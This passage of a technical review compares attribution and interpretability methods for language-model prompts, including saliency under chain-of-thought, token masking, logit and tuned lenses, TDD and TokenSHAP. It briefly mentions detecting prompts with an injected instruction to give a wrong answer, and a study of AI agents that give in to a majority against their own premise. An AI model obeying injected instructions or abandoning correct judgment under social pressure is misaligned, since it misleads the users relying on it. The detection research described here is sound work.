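The researchers marked the relevant tokens in each question by hand. These were mostly numbers and words like "twice" in the mathematics questions, and words like "heads", "not" and "flips" in the coin questions. They then scored each token for its effect on the final answer, using the gradient norm and input times gradient, each in an ordinary and a contrastive version. For yes-or-no questions and film reviews, the foil was the opposite answer. For the other two datasets it was the correct answer, so they could compute a contrastive score only when GPT-J was wrong.

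Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of relevant tokens on all four datasets and with all four methods, although Wu and colleagues had expected it to raise them.

They next reworded the coin and mathematics questions, changing "In 10 years, Melanie will be 18 years old", for example, to "Melanie will be 18 years old in 10 years". With chain-of-thought, the average score of the relevant tokens differed less between the two versions. Two smaller models mostly showed the same pattern, but GPT-Neo did not show it on the coin questions.

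Finally, Wu and colleagues ran five questions from each dataset 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of each word. The scores of relevant tokens clustered more tightly with chain-of-thought than without it. They suggest that chain-of-thought makes a model treat the words of a question more consistently, which may make its answers more consistently accurate.

### Smaller scores also vary less

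The first finding makes the other two hard to interpret. Suppose a token scores 10 on the original question and 14 on the reworded one, and chain-of-thought divides every score by ten, giving 1 and 1.4. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 0.4, but the second score is still 40 percent higher than the first, so the scores are no steadier relative to their size.

The usual way to allow for this is the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation $\sigma$ by the mean $\mu$. Multiplying every score by a positive constant $c$ leaves it unchanged:

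$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \frac{c\,\sigma}{c\,\mu}$$

Wu and colleagues do not report this figure or any other measure of variation relative to the mean. They plot the spread on vertical axes with different scales, and for the coin questions they ask readers to take the smaller scale as evidence of steadiness. They describe the chain-of-thought scores on the mathematics questions as "relatively constant", so some of the effect there may remain after correcting for the mean, but we can't tell how much from the published plots.

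Chain-of-thought tended to lower the scores of all tokens, relevant or not, which suggests a general change of scale. In the saliency maps that Wu and colleagues show for one film review, every score fell, but the earlier tokens became more important relative to the rest. The relevant words could therefore have gained attribution mass (their share of the total score) even as their scores fell. A lower score for the question is also unsurprising because the answer can draw on the reasoning tokens that follow the question.

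The question can still matter a lot by shaping that reasoning. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024) studied prompts that ask for reasoning with an instruction instead of examples. When the model reasoned correctly, saliency was high from the question to the instruction, and from both to the written reasoning. When it reasoned badly, at least one of these links was usually weak. Wu and colleagues measured only the effect on the final answer.

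A further problem with the repeated runs is that, without chain-of-thought, nearly all the spread in scores comes from explaining different answers. The text before the answer is normally just "The answer is", so two runs that end in the same answer have the same scores. On the five mathematics questions, GPT-J gave between 9 and 16 different answers in 20 runs. For chain-of-thought, Wu and colleagues counted different combinations of explanation and answer, so it is unclear how often the final answer changed. If it changed less often than without chain-of-thought, that alone could make the clusters tighter. This objection is weaker for the coin questions. Standard prompting produced only two answers per question there, which left little room for spread, yet the chain-of-thought clusters were still tight.

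These results also probably don't explain why chain-of-thought improves accuracy, because accuracy clearly improved only on film reviews, from 25 correct answers to 32. GPT-J got one of the 50 original mathematics questions right without chain-of-thought and two with it, so steady scores on those questions would mostly have been for wrong answers.

The results also depend on which tokens the researchers count as relevant. For a review that called a film "as visually bland as a dentist's waiting room", they chose "bland", "dentist" and "waiting", but someone else might have added "visually" or left out "waiting". GPT-J's own explanation treated "visually bland" as praise, so the words a person considers relevant may be a poor guide to how this model used them.

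Wu and colleagues report that their four saliency methods produced significantly different values, though all four gave lower scores with chain-of-thought. That consistency makes the finding more robust, but the methods all start from gradients and could share the same errors. Other measures sometimes match more closely. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) found that attention and saliency scores behaved very similarly in the chain-of-thought cases it compared.

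A repeat of the experiment could now use a model of about the same size that does benefit from chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that chain-of-thought raised the average accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B on 25 tasks from 46 to 69 percent. However, it has become harder to get answers without reasoning for comparison. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time.

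### Hiding parts of the examples

Bai and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. A typical prompt in their experiments starts with an instruction to sort news articles into four topics. Then come four examples in the form "Article: …" and "Answer: Business", and finally a new article followed by "Answer:". They divided the tokens of the examples into groups:

- Template tokens are words like "Article:" and "Answer:", along with the line breaks.
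- Stopword tokens are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of", taken from a short list.
- Content tokens are the remaining words of the example articles.
- Label tokens are the answers, such as "Business". These always stayed visible, as did the instruction.

The model first processes the whole prompt as usual. When it reaches the new article, the researchers block attention from there to one or more groups of tokens in the examples, so the new article gets no information directly from the hidden states at those positions. The example tokens can still attend to each other, because the block applies only to the new article and what follows it.

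Bai and colleagues call a group of tokens performance-critical if it passes two tests. Let $H_P$ be the hidden states of the whole prompt before the new article, $H^*$ those of the group, and $\text{Acc}(H)$ the accuracy when the new article can draw only on $H$. Then

$$\text{Acc}(H^*) \gg \text{Acc}(\varnothing) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Acc}(H_P) \gg \text{Acc}(H_P \setminus H^*)$$

So the group should raise accuracy a lot on its own, and hiding it should lower accuracy a lot. These conditions resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they use accuracy over a dataset instead of the probability of one answer. In practice, the labels and the instruction stay visible even when the formula omits them.

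The six classification tasks cover news topics, encyclopedia articles, film reviews, types of question, and two tests of whether one statement follows from another. The main models were OpenLlama 3B and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. For these models, the researchers averaged results over 15 random choices of examples and used up to 500 test cases per task. They also tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 3.

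With the full prompt, Llama 33B averaged 81.6 percent accuracy. Hiding the content tokens lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, while hiding the template tokens lowered it by 32.7. With only one group visible besides the labels and the instruction, accuracy was 79.2 percent for template tokens, 72.3 for stopwords and 47.9 for content tokens.

With the Llama tokeniser, an average prompt had about 221 content tokens, 45 stopword tokens and 53 template tokens, so content tokens were not at a disadvantage in number. Bai and colleagues also ran a test in which the model could use only the labels and ten tokens from one group when processing the new text. Mistral 7B scored 76.3 percent with template tokens, 70.8 percent with stopwords and 58.0 percent with content tokens. It scored 67.6 percent with ten tokens drawn at random from all groups.

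The pattern was similar in translation and in answering common-sense questions, so it is not limited to choosing a label. Question words are a partial exception. In the task of classifying questions by the type of answer they need, words like "who" and "when" count as content. There, content tokens alone gave 67.3 percent in the chat version of Llama 2 13B, slightly more than the 65.6 percent from template tokens alone. Bai and colleagues suggest that training on questions and answers may have made question words more important.

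### The line breaks

The 32.7-point figure overstates the importance of "Article:" and "Answer:" because it includes the effect of hiding line breaks. In the main experiment, line breaks counted as both template and stopword tokens, so the researchers hid them along with either group. An appendix repeats the test with the line breaks visible. The caption there labels them as hidden, but the text describes them as visible, and the results fit the text.

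The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each group is hidden.

| Model | Content | Stopwords and line breaks | Template words and line breaks | Template words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | −2.0 | −9.1 | −37.6 | −12.8 |
| Llama 13B | +0.2 | −2.4 | −31.5 | −17.9 |
| Llama 33B | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 | −9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 | −7.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 | −2.4 |
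| Mistral 7B | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 | −3.8 |

Template words still matter more than content in every row, but for Llama 2 13B the difference is only about one point. The line breaks and the template words seem to substitute for each other. Llama 33B loses little without the line breaks and stopwords, and a moderate amount without the template words, but far more when both the template words and the line breaks are removed. An explanation based on testing each separately would miss how much the model depends on having at least one of them.

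Gemma 3 4B, the newest model in the study, also performed well without template tokens. Across three tasks, it scored 81.4 percent with them hidden, 86.0 percent with stopwords hidden, and 18.0 percent with only the content visible.

Some of these losses probably have little to do with how well the model classifies the text. With template words and line breaks hidden, Llama 2 13B scored 0.5 percent on news topics. Naming the same topic every time would score about 25 percent, so the model must usually have written something that wasn't one of the four topics. With the line breaks visible, it scored 71.1 percent. The hidden tokens help at least partly by indicating that a topic should come next.

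Bai and colleagues also tested what makes template words useful by replacing "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings of letters. Llama 33B fell from 81.6 to 68.2 percent when every example used the same strings, and to 64.2 percent when the strings differed between examples. For this model, then, much of the benefit doesn't depend on what the words mean. Llama 7B was far more sensitive, dropping from 74.8 to 15.5 percent even when the strings were the same in every example.

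### How information moves into template words

Hiding nearly all the words of the examples from the new article reduces the model's performance only a little, probably because other positions have already taken in what those words contain. Through attention, the hidden state over "Answer:" can draw on the whole article before it, and the one over a comma can draw on the words before it. By the time the model reaches the new article, these positions may hold a summary of the examples' content.

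To test this, Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the examples before the model processed them. Hiding those words prevents the model from using them directly when it processes the new article, but the template and stopword tokens can still carry information from them. Deletion removes that information too. Llama 33B scored 80.1 percent with the content words hidden and 70.4 percent with them deleted, while Llama 7B scored 72.8 and 54.9 percent. Across the four main models, scores were 5.5 to 17.9 points lower with deletion than with hiding.

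This is good evidence that information had moved, but not that all of it went into template words and stopwords. The labels were also visible and could have gathered the same information. Deletion also leaves examples made of little more than "the", punctuation and an answer, which could confuse the model simply because they are unlike normal text.

Earlier work had found that labels do collect information from the examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, measured the flow between pairs of positions in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each layer $\ell$, they multiplied every attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, then added up the results over the attention heads $h$:

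$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the table of attention weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The entry for positions $i$ and $j$ estimates how much the flow from $j$ to $i$ matters. The flow from the example text to the labels was strong in early layers, and the flow from the labels to the position that produces the answer became the strongest in later layers.

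Wang and colleagues then blocked the flow of information into the labels without deleting any text. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the predictions of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers had almost no effect, and isolating randomly chosen non-label words also had almost none. This timing fits the idea that labels collect information early and pass it on later. The result is more direct evidence that information moves between tokens than the deletion test, although it concerns labels, not "Answer:" or commas. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that template and stopword tokens partly serve the same function.

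### When a comma deserves a high score

One of Bai and colleagues' examples is an article about Richard Branson's plan for commercial space flights, with the answer "Technology". A saliency map that shades a comma in this example darkest could be faithful, even though most people would expect "space" and "flights" to matter more than a comma or the word "Answer:". If the comma's hidden state contains a summary of the words before it, and the model uses that summary to classify the new article, then the comma's position contributed to the answer.

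The meaning of such a map depends on what the method scores. Attention weights in a late layer show which positions the model uses in that layer, so "Answer:" can correctly get a large weight even when the information came from "space". A gradient with respect to the original embeddings also includes the indirect path from "space" through "Answer:" to the output, so it can attribute information to "space" even after that information has moved. "Answer:" may still get a high score, because its embedding affects what information reaches its position and how later positions use it.

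The same difference explains why the content of the examples can look both important and unimportant. For Llama 33B, deleting the content lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, while hiding it from the new article lowered accuracy by 1.5. Other tokens can still use the content when it is hidden from the new article, so hiding only tests whether the model still needs the content's positions after that. The deletion result is the one that matters for deciding which words to cut from a prompt, while the hiding result is more useful for deciding which hidden states to keep in memory once the model has processed the examples.

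## Projecting prompt tokens into the vocabulary: Token Distribution Dynamics

Hiding tokens shows whether a model still needs the information at their positions, but not what that information is. Embedding projection partly reveals that information by applying the language model head to each token's hidden state. Feng and colleagues used these projections to compute attribution scores in a method called Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD). In their tests, TDD beat gradients and attention, but most of the prompts were only a few words long, and the tests favour methods of this kind.

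### The logit lens

TDD builds on the logit lens, which comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post examines the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and holds 1,600 numbers for each token. The logit lens projects the hidden states of every layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_i^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(h_i^\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

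Here $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling step before the head. In GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words that were right only in part of speech. A reasonable guess usually formed around the middle of the network, and later layers refined it. After "an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive".

These projections make sense because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates across layers. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the lens would then produce nonsense. An unreadable projection is therefore not evidence that the information is missing.

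Even in GPT-2, the lens misses some information. One test text contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low in the projections at that position until the last few layers. The model had stored the word in a form or at a position where the lens did not reveal it.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended vocabulary projection from hidden states to the model's weights. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the resulting changes in its weights, they got words that express opinions about films. Projecting the weights describes the model in general, so it can't explain why a particular prompt produced a particular output.

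### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the top prediction was often the input token rather than a token that could follow it.

The logit lens can also be biased. Averaged over many texts, it gives some words more probability in the middle layers than they get in the model's final output. For GPT-Neo, this bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, on a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

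The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before projecting it:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_i^\ell) = \text{LogitLens}\big(h_i^\ell A_\ell + b_\ell\big)$$

Training adjusts a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without changing the model itself. This greatly reduced the bias, and the lens seems to use much the same features as the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased directions in the hidden states of a Pythia model, those that had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

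They also used the tuned lens to detect prompts with an injected instruction to print a wrong answer. It detected them almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler method that measures how unusual the hidden states are did at least as well on all but one task.

The choice of lens makes no difference for TDD, because its scores use only the last layer, where the hidden state needs no correction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens and a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, give the same result at that layer.

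Feng and colleagues make the broader claim that the head gives interpretable distributions for every prompt token at every layer in five models, including BLOOM. This is hard to reconcile with what Belrose and colleagues found. Part of the evidence for the claim is that the projections get steadily closer to the final prediction with each layer, but projections that start as nonsense could do that too. The attribution scores don't depend on whether the broader claim is true.

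### From projections to scores

Suppose we want to know why a model produced a target token $t$ and not an alternative $a$. Let $p_{i:j}(w)$ be the probability that the model gives to $w$ as the next token when its whole input is tokens $i$ to $j$ of the prompt. The preference for the target is

$$d_{i:j} = p_{i:j}(t) - p_{i:j}(a)$$

and is set to zero for an empty text. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the three variants of TDD give token $i$ the scores

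$$c_i^{\text{forward}} = d_{1:i} - d_{1:i-1}$$

$$c_i^{\text{backward}} = d_{i:n} - d_{i+1:n}$$

$$c_i^{\text{bidirectional}} = c_i^{\text{forward}} + c_i^{\text{backward}}$$

The forward variant adds the prompt's words one at a time, starting with the first, and measures how much each one changes the preference. The backward variant does the same but starts with the last word and works back to the first.

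In the prompt "Joel complains about those", the target is "drivers" and the alternative is "driver". All probabilities below are invented, and are percentages of the whole vocabulary. The forward variant gives:

| Text | "drivers" | "driver" | Preference | Score of the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Joel: 0.00 |
| Joel complains | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | complains: 0.00 |
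| Joel complains about | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about: 0.10 |
| Joel complains about those | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | those: 1.80 |

The backward variant gives:

| Text | "drivers" | "driver" | Preference | Score of the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| those | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | those: 0.19 |
| about those | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | about: 0.38 |
| complains about those | 1.80 | 0.09 | 1.71 | complains: 1.14 |
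| Joel complains about those | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | Joel: 0.19 |

Each set of scores adds up to 1.90, the preference after the full prompt. This sum resembles the completeness property of integrated gradients. The bidirectional scores add up to twice as much, and among them "those" scores 1.99 and "complains" 1.14.

The two variants identify different words as most important. In every row of the second table, "drivers" is 20 times as likely as "driver", so "those" alone determines the choice between singular and plural. Yet "complains" scores six times as high as "those", because it makes both nouns more likely, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

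Contrastive gradients avoid this problem when they use logits, and using logits would work here too. If the preference were the difference in logits, "those" would get a backward score of about 3 and every other word would get zero.

TDD's scores also depend on the order in which it adds the words. Computing Shapley values would require all 24 orders of the four words, while TDD's bidirectional variant uses only two, left to right and right to left.

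### One pass or many

The forward variant needs only one pass through the model. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a single run on the full prompt gives every row of the first table.

The second table needs a separate run for each row, because removing "Joel" changes the hidden states of all the words after it. Feng and colleagues contrast TDD with masking methods, which need a run for every token, but this contrast holds only for the forward variant, because the backward variant is itself a kind of masking. It scores "complains" by comparing a run that includes the word with one that leaves it out, and both runs leave out "Joel".

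On LLaMA2-7B, Feng and colleagues measured 0.14 seconds per prompt for the forward variant, 0.60 for contrastive gradients and 0.91 for the backward variant. The gap would widen with longer prompts, because the backward variant processes 500,500 tokens across all its runs on a 1,000-token prompt, while a gradient always takes one forward and one backward pass.

Any system that returns the probabilities of "drivers" and "driver" after a given text is enough to compute the scores for both variants, even without access to the hidden states.

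### Tests on short sentences

Feng and colleagues compared TDD with other methods on 11 datasets from BLiMP, the source of Joel's sentence, using GPT-2 large, GPT-J, BLOOM, Pythia and LLaMA2. Every test replaced some of the words with spaces and measured the target's probability divided by the combined probability of the target and the alternative.

Their AOPC restores the highest-scored words first, so higher is better. Their sufficiency removes those words first, so lower is better.

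The table gives averages over the 11 datasets, in percent. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per token.

| Method | GPT-2: AOPC | GPT-2: sufficiency | LLaMA2-7B: AOPC | LLaMA2-7B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 64.1 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.7 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 63.7 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
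| Contrastive input times gradient | 64.7 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| TDD forward | 67.3 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 52.7 |
| TDD backward | 70.5 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| TDD bidirectional | 70.0 | 55.2 | 65.5 | 52.0 |

All three variants did better than the other methods on both measures. Results were similar for the other three models, and also for LLaMA2 with 13 billion parameters and OPT with 30 billion, so the advantage is unlikely to be specific to one model.

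But these tests compare TDD only with methods based on gradients or attention, not with the obvious competitor, a method that masks one word at a time. Both the backward variant and the tests run the model on incomplete prompts, the variant to score words and the tests to judge those scores. If a model reacts strangely to missing words, this may affect both the backward scores and the tests, but it wouldn't affect a gradient on the intact prompt.

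It also has no random scores, so we can't tell how far 60 or 65 percent is above chance.

The example prompts for the 11 datasets are two to six words long. For "Susan revealed", which the model should continue with "herself" rather than "themselves", there are only two ways to rank the words. In sentences like Joel's, the last word decides the answer, so a rule that always ranked the last word first would also do well. Feng and colleagues did not test such a rule.

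The forward variant tends to favour late words, because at an early position the model is predicting the next word there, not the word that follows the whole prompt. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", where the model should prefer "like" to "hate". Neither word is likely to come straight after "novel", so the preference there is close to zero whatever the model has learned about the design. The preference can grow only once "I really" makes a verb likely, so the method attributes to those words what "novel" and "fantastic" contributed. The backward variant largely avoids this, since all its runs end in "really".

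The results for individual datasets fit this explanation. In one dataset, a typical prompt is "The sketch of those trucks", which the model should continue with "hasn't", not "haven't". The deciding noun, "sketch", comes early, and "trucks" is a distraction. On this dataset, the forward variant scored 50.3 percent on AOPC for GPT-2, compared with 56.6 for contrastive input times gradient, 62.7 for the backward variant and 63.0 for attention rollout. Where the deciding word came at the end, in prompts like "Raymond is selling this", the forward variant scored 71.0 percent and the better of the two contrastive gradient methods scored 64.1.

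Another experiment left out the alternative and scored words only by their effect on the target's probability. This barely changed the backward variant's AOPC for LLaMA2-7B, from 63.7 percent to 63.8, but lowered it for GPT-2 from 70.5 to 67.5. Subtracting the alternative's probability may therefore add little in some models, as in the invented example, where nearly all of the preference comes from the probability of "drivers".

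Feng and colleagues also tested longer inputs, asking GPT-2 for the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review. TDD scored 69.5 percent on AOPC for news and 63.3 percent for reviews, while the best other method scored 66.3 and 56.3 percent. This is some evidence that TDD's advantage extends beyond very short prompts, although the tests still work by blanking out words. Prompts with hundreds of irrelevant words are a separate challenge.

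### Removing toxic words from prompts

Attribution scores can also help control what a model generates. Feng and colleagues took 1,225 prompts known to lead to toxic text and used TDD to find the tokens most responsible, with a list of toxic words as the targets and all other tokens as the alternatives. They replaced the top 15 percent of each prompt's tokens with spaces, which is about two tokens in a prompt of 10 to 15, and had GPT-2 generate 20 more tokens.

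An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the results:

| Treatment | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Blocking toxic words in the output | 0.36 |
| Blanking random prompt tokens | 0.31 |
| Blanking tokens chosen by contrastive input times gradient | 0.26 |
| Blanking tokens chosen by contrastive gradient norm | 0.24 |
| Blanking tokens chosen by TDD | 0.20 |

Blanking random tokens accounts for 0.18 of the 0.29 fall from 0.49 to 0.20, and that alone beats the word filter's 0.36. Choosing the tokens with TDD adds another 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the better of the two gradient methods. TDD therefore finds tokens that matter, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on finding them.

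In another control, Feng and colleagues swapped the targets and the alternatives, so that TDD picked the tokens that most favoured non-toxic text. Removing those tokens should have raised toxicity, or at least not lowered it, yet toxicity still fell to 0.33. Many of these prompts apparently stop producing toxic text when almost any two tokens are removed. The output stayed about as fluent as before, as measured by a larger GPT-2 model.

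The sentiment experiment has an even stronger control result. Feng and colleagues replaced the highest-scored token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "positive" or "negative". Inserting "positive" raised the share of positive continuations from 52 to 78 percent, but replacing a random token with it raised the share to 72 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the word itself, and TDD's choice of position accounted for only 6 of the 26 points. Similarly, inserting "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from 48 to 87 percent with TDD and to 81 percent with random positions.

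### Learned prompts and two-dimensional plots

"Embedding projection" can also refer to two other techniques, neither of which gives prompt tokens attribution scores.

Prompt tuning trains a few extra embeddings at the start of the input until the model does well on a task, while the model's weights stay fixed. These embeddings don't correspond to real words, so people sometimes replace each with the nearest real token and read the result as a description of what the prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that such readings can be arbitrary. A learned prompt can work well on one task while its nearest tokens form unrelated text or even describe a contradictory task.

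In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) trained 20 embeddings for a small LLaMA model on a question-answering task, starting from different positions. The embeddings' final positions depended strongly on their starting positions, and some stayed far from the embeddings that the model normally receives. Training took longer from distant starting points, but the final performance was the same. The researchers did not test nearest-token readings, but their results suggest why an embedding's position may be a poor guide to its meaning.

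The other technique reduces embeddings or hidden states to a two-dimensional plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most. t-SNE instead arranges the points so that close neighbours stay close, but it may distort larger distances. Sedov and colleagues used both. Such plots can suggest groupings, but they lose information. For example, the points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) are 50 units apart but coincide in a plot of their first two coordinates. Even a perfectly accurate plot would show only which vectors are similar, not which of them affected the output.

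### Reading filler tokens and prompts in newer models

Recent work uses the logit lens to read what a position contains, then checks the reading by changing the hidden states. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studies filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots have no content, but they give the model extra positions for computation. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 percent, although the model wrote no reasoning.

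One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. On questions like this, the logit lens tended to show the first number over the first few dots and the second number over later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, which suggests that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

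To check that the answer depended on this information, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that differed in only one of the two numbers. They took what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question, the source, and inserted it while the model processed the other. When the first number differed, this raised the source question's answer 70 places among the possible next tokens, from rank 88 to rank 18. Inserting only what was stored at the 12 positions where the lens had most often found this number raised the answer 65 places, while using the other 41 positions raised it 12.

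This is stronger evidence than a readable projection alone, because the lens predicted which positions would matter. The effect on the model's answer was smaller. In a simpler task with one recalled fact and 100 dots, the transplant made the model give the other question's answer 13 percent of the time.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden numbers and words without knowing them in advance. They combined the projections from all filler positions into a list of 50 tokens and asked a second language model, the judge, what the first had been working out. Across the tasks, the best judge was right for 82 to 94 percent of the questions the first model had answered correctly. Its success often relied on clues in the list, such as the names of elements. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, keeping only the numbers in the list lowered the judge's accuracy from 82 to 36 percent.

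For prompts with ordinary words, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens. It multiplies a hidden state by a matrix before applying the head, as the tuned lens does, but the matrix comes from gradients:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

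This is the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ on the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. The resulting words are those that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next.

In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only fragments of words before that. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The tuned lens is trained to match the final answer, which makes it less useful for finding intermediate steps.

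Gurnee and colleagues also tested how a question changes the projections of the text that follows it. They gave the model the same passage after each of two questions. One asked for the next word, and the other asked for that word's part of speech. Words like "adjective" appeared in the projections at three positions in the passage after the second question, and at none after the first. Since the passage was identical, the question must have caused the difference.

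The model predicted "unacceptable" as the next word, though, which is an adjective. It had evidently used the grammar of the passage even though no word for that grammar appeared in the projections. A concept's absence from a projection is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

A word that does appear can also mislead, because some words turn up in many projections regardless of the prompt. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies AI agents that give in to a majority, and looks for traces of their original premise in the hidden state of the last prompt token. To control for words that turn up regardless, it counts how often a relevant name appears among the top 100 words and subtracts how often an unrelated name does.

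All three lenses also work mainly with single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. A projection might then rank one piece highly while leaving it unclear which word, if any, the model was going to write.

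## Removing or masking prompt tokens and measuring the change

A word can appear in a projection without affecting the output. To test whether a model depends on a word in the prompt, an investigator can remove the word and see how the response changes. Methods of this kind differ in how they remove words, how many they remove at once and how they measure the change.

### Leave-one-out and redundant words

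The simplest method, leave-one-out or occlusion, removes one token at a time. If $y$ is the model's response to the prompt $x$, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus x_i)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The response stays fixed, so the model doesn't generate anything new. A prompt of 100 tokens takes 101 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each token.

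Leave-one-out fails when words carry the same information. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that contains both "publish" and "publishing". The model needs only one of these words to identify the prompt's topic, so removing either one hardly changes the response, and both get low scores. Removing both should change the response a lot, but leave-one-out removes only one word at a time. The paper doesn't report how far the probability falls when one or both words are missing.

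A game with two words shows the problem. In one version, the output is 1 if at least one word is present, and in the other, only if both are.

| Words present | Output if either word is enough | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Leave-one-out scores** | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| **Shapley values** | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

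When either word is enough, removing one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Shapley values instead start with no words and add them in every possible order. The word that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (1 + 0) / 2. For $n$ words, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

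where $N$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

Shapley values give credit to redundant words, but two words each score ½ whether either one is enough to produce the output or both are needed. The scores therefore don't show whether deleting one word would change the output, whereas leave-one-out shows this correctly in both cases.

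### Sampling: TokenSHAP

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the prompt's words, which is more than a million for a 20-word prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) samples subsets instead. The model writes a new response to each sampled subset, and the subset's value is the similarity of that response to the original. Similarity is based on which words the two responses contain, with more weight on rare words. The method works on any model that returns text, but this measure counts a good paraphrase as a large change and an added "not" as a very small one.

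TokenSHAP scores a token by taking the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain it and subtracting the average over those that don't. This score differs slightly from the Shapley value because it weights all subsets equally. For example, if any one of three words is enough to produce the output, each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but the difference of averages over all subsets is 1/4. TokenSHAP then rescales its scores, which makes them match the Shapley values in this symmetrical example but not in general.

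The sample always includes the prompts that lack exactly one token. With only these prompts, TokenSHAP ranks the tokens just as leave-one-out would with the same similarity measure, so it needs additional random subsets to detect redundancy, and it may need many. When Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared their estimates with the scores from all subsets, adding random subsets improved the estimates only once the sample covered about 40 percent of the total. That is about 400 responses for a 10-word prompt and 400,000 for a 20-word prompt. On longer prompts, the practical option is to score phrases or sentences instead of words.

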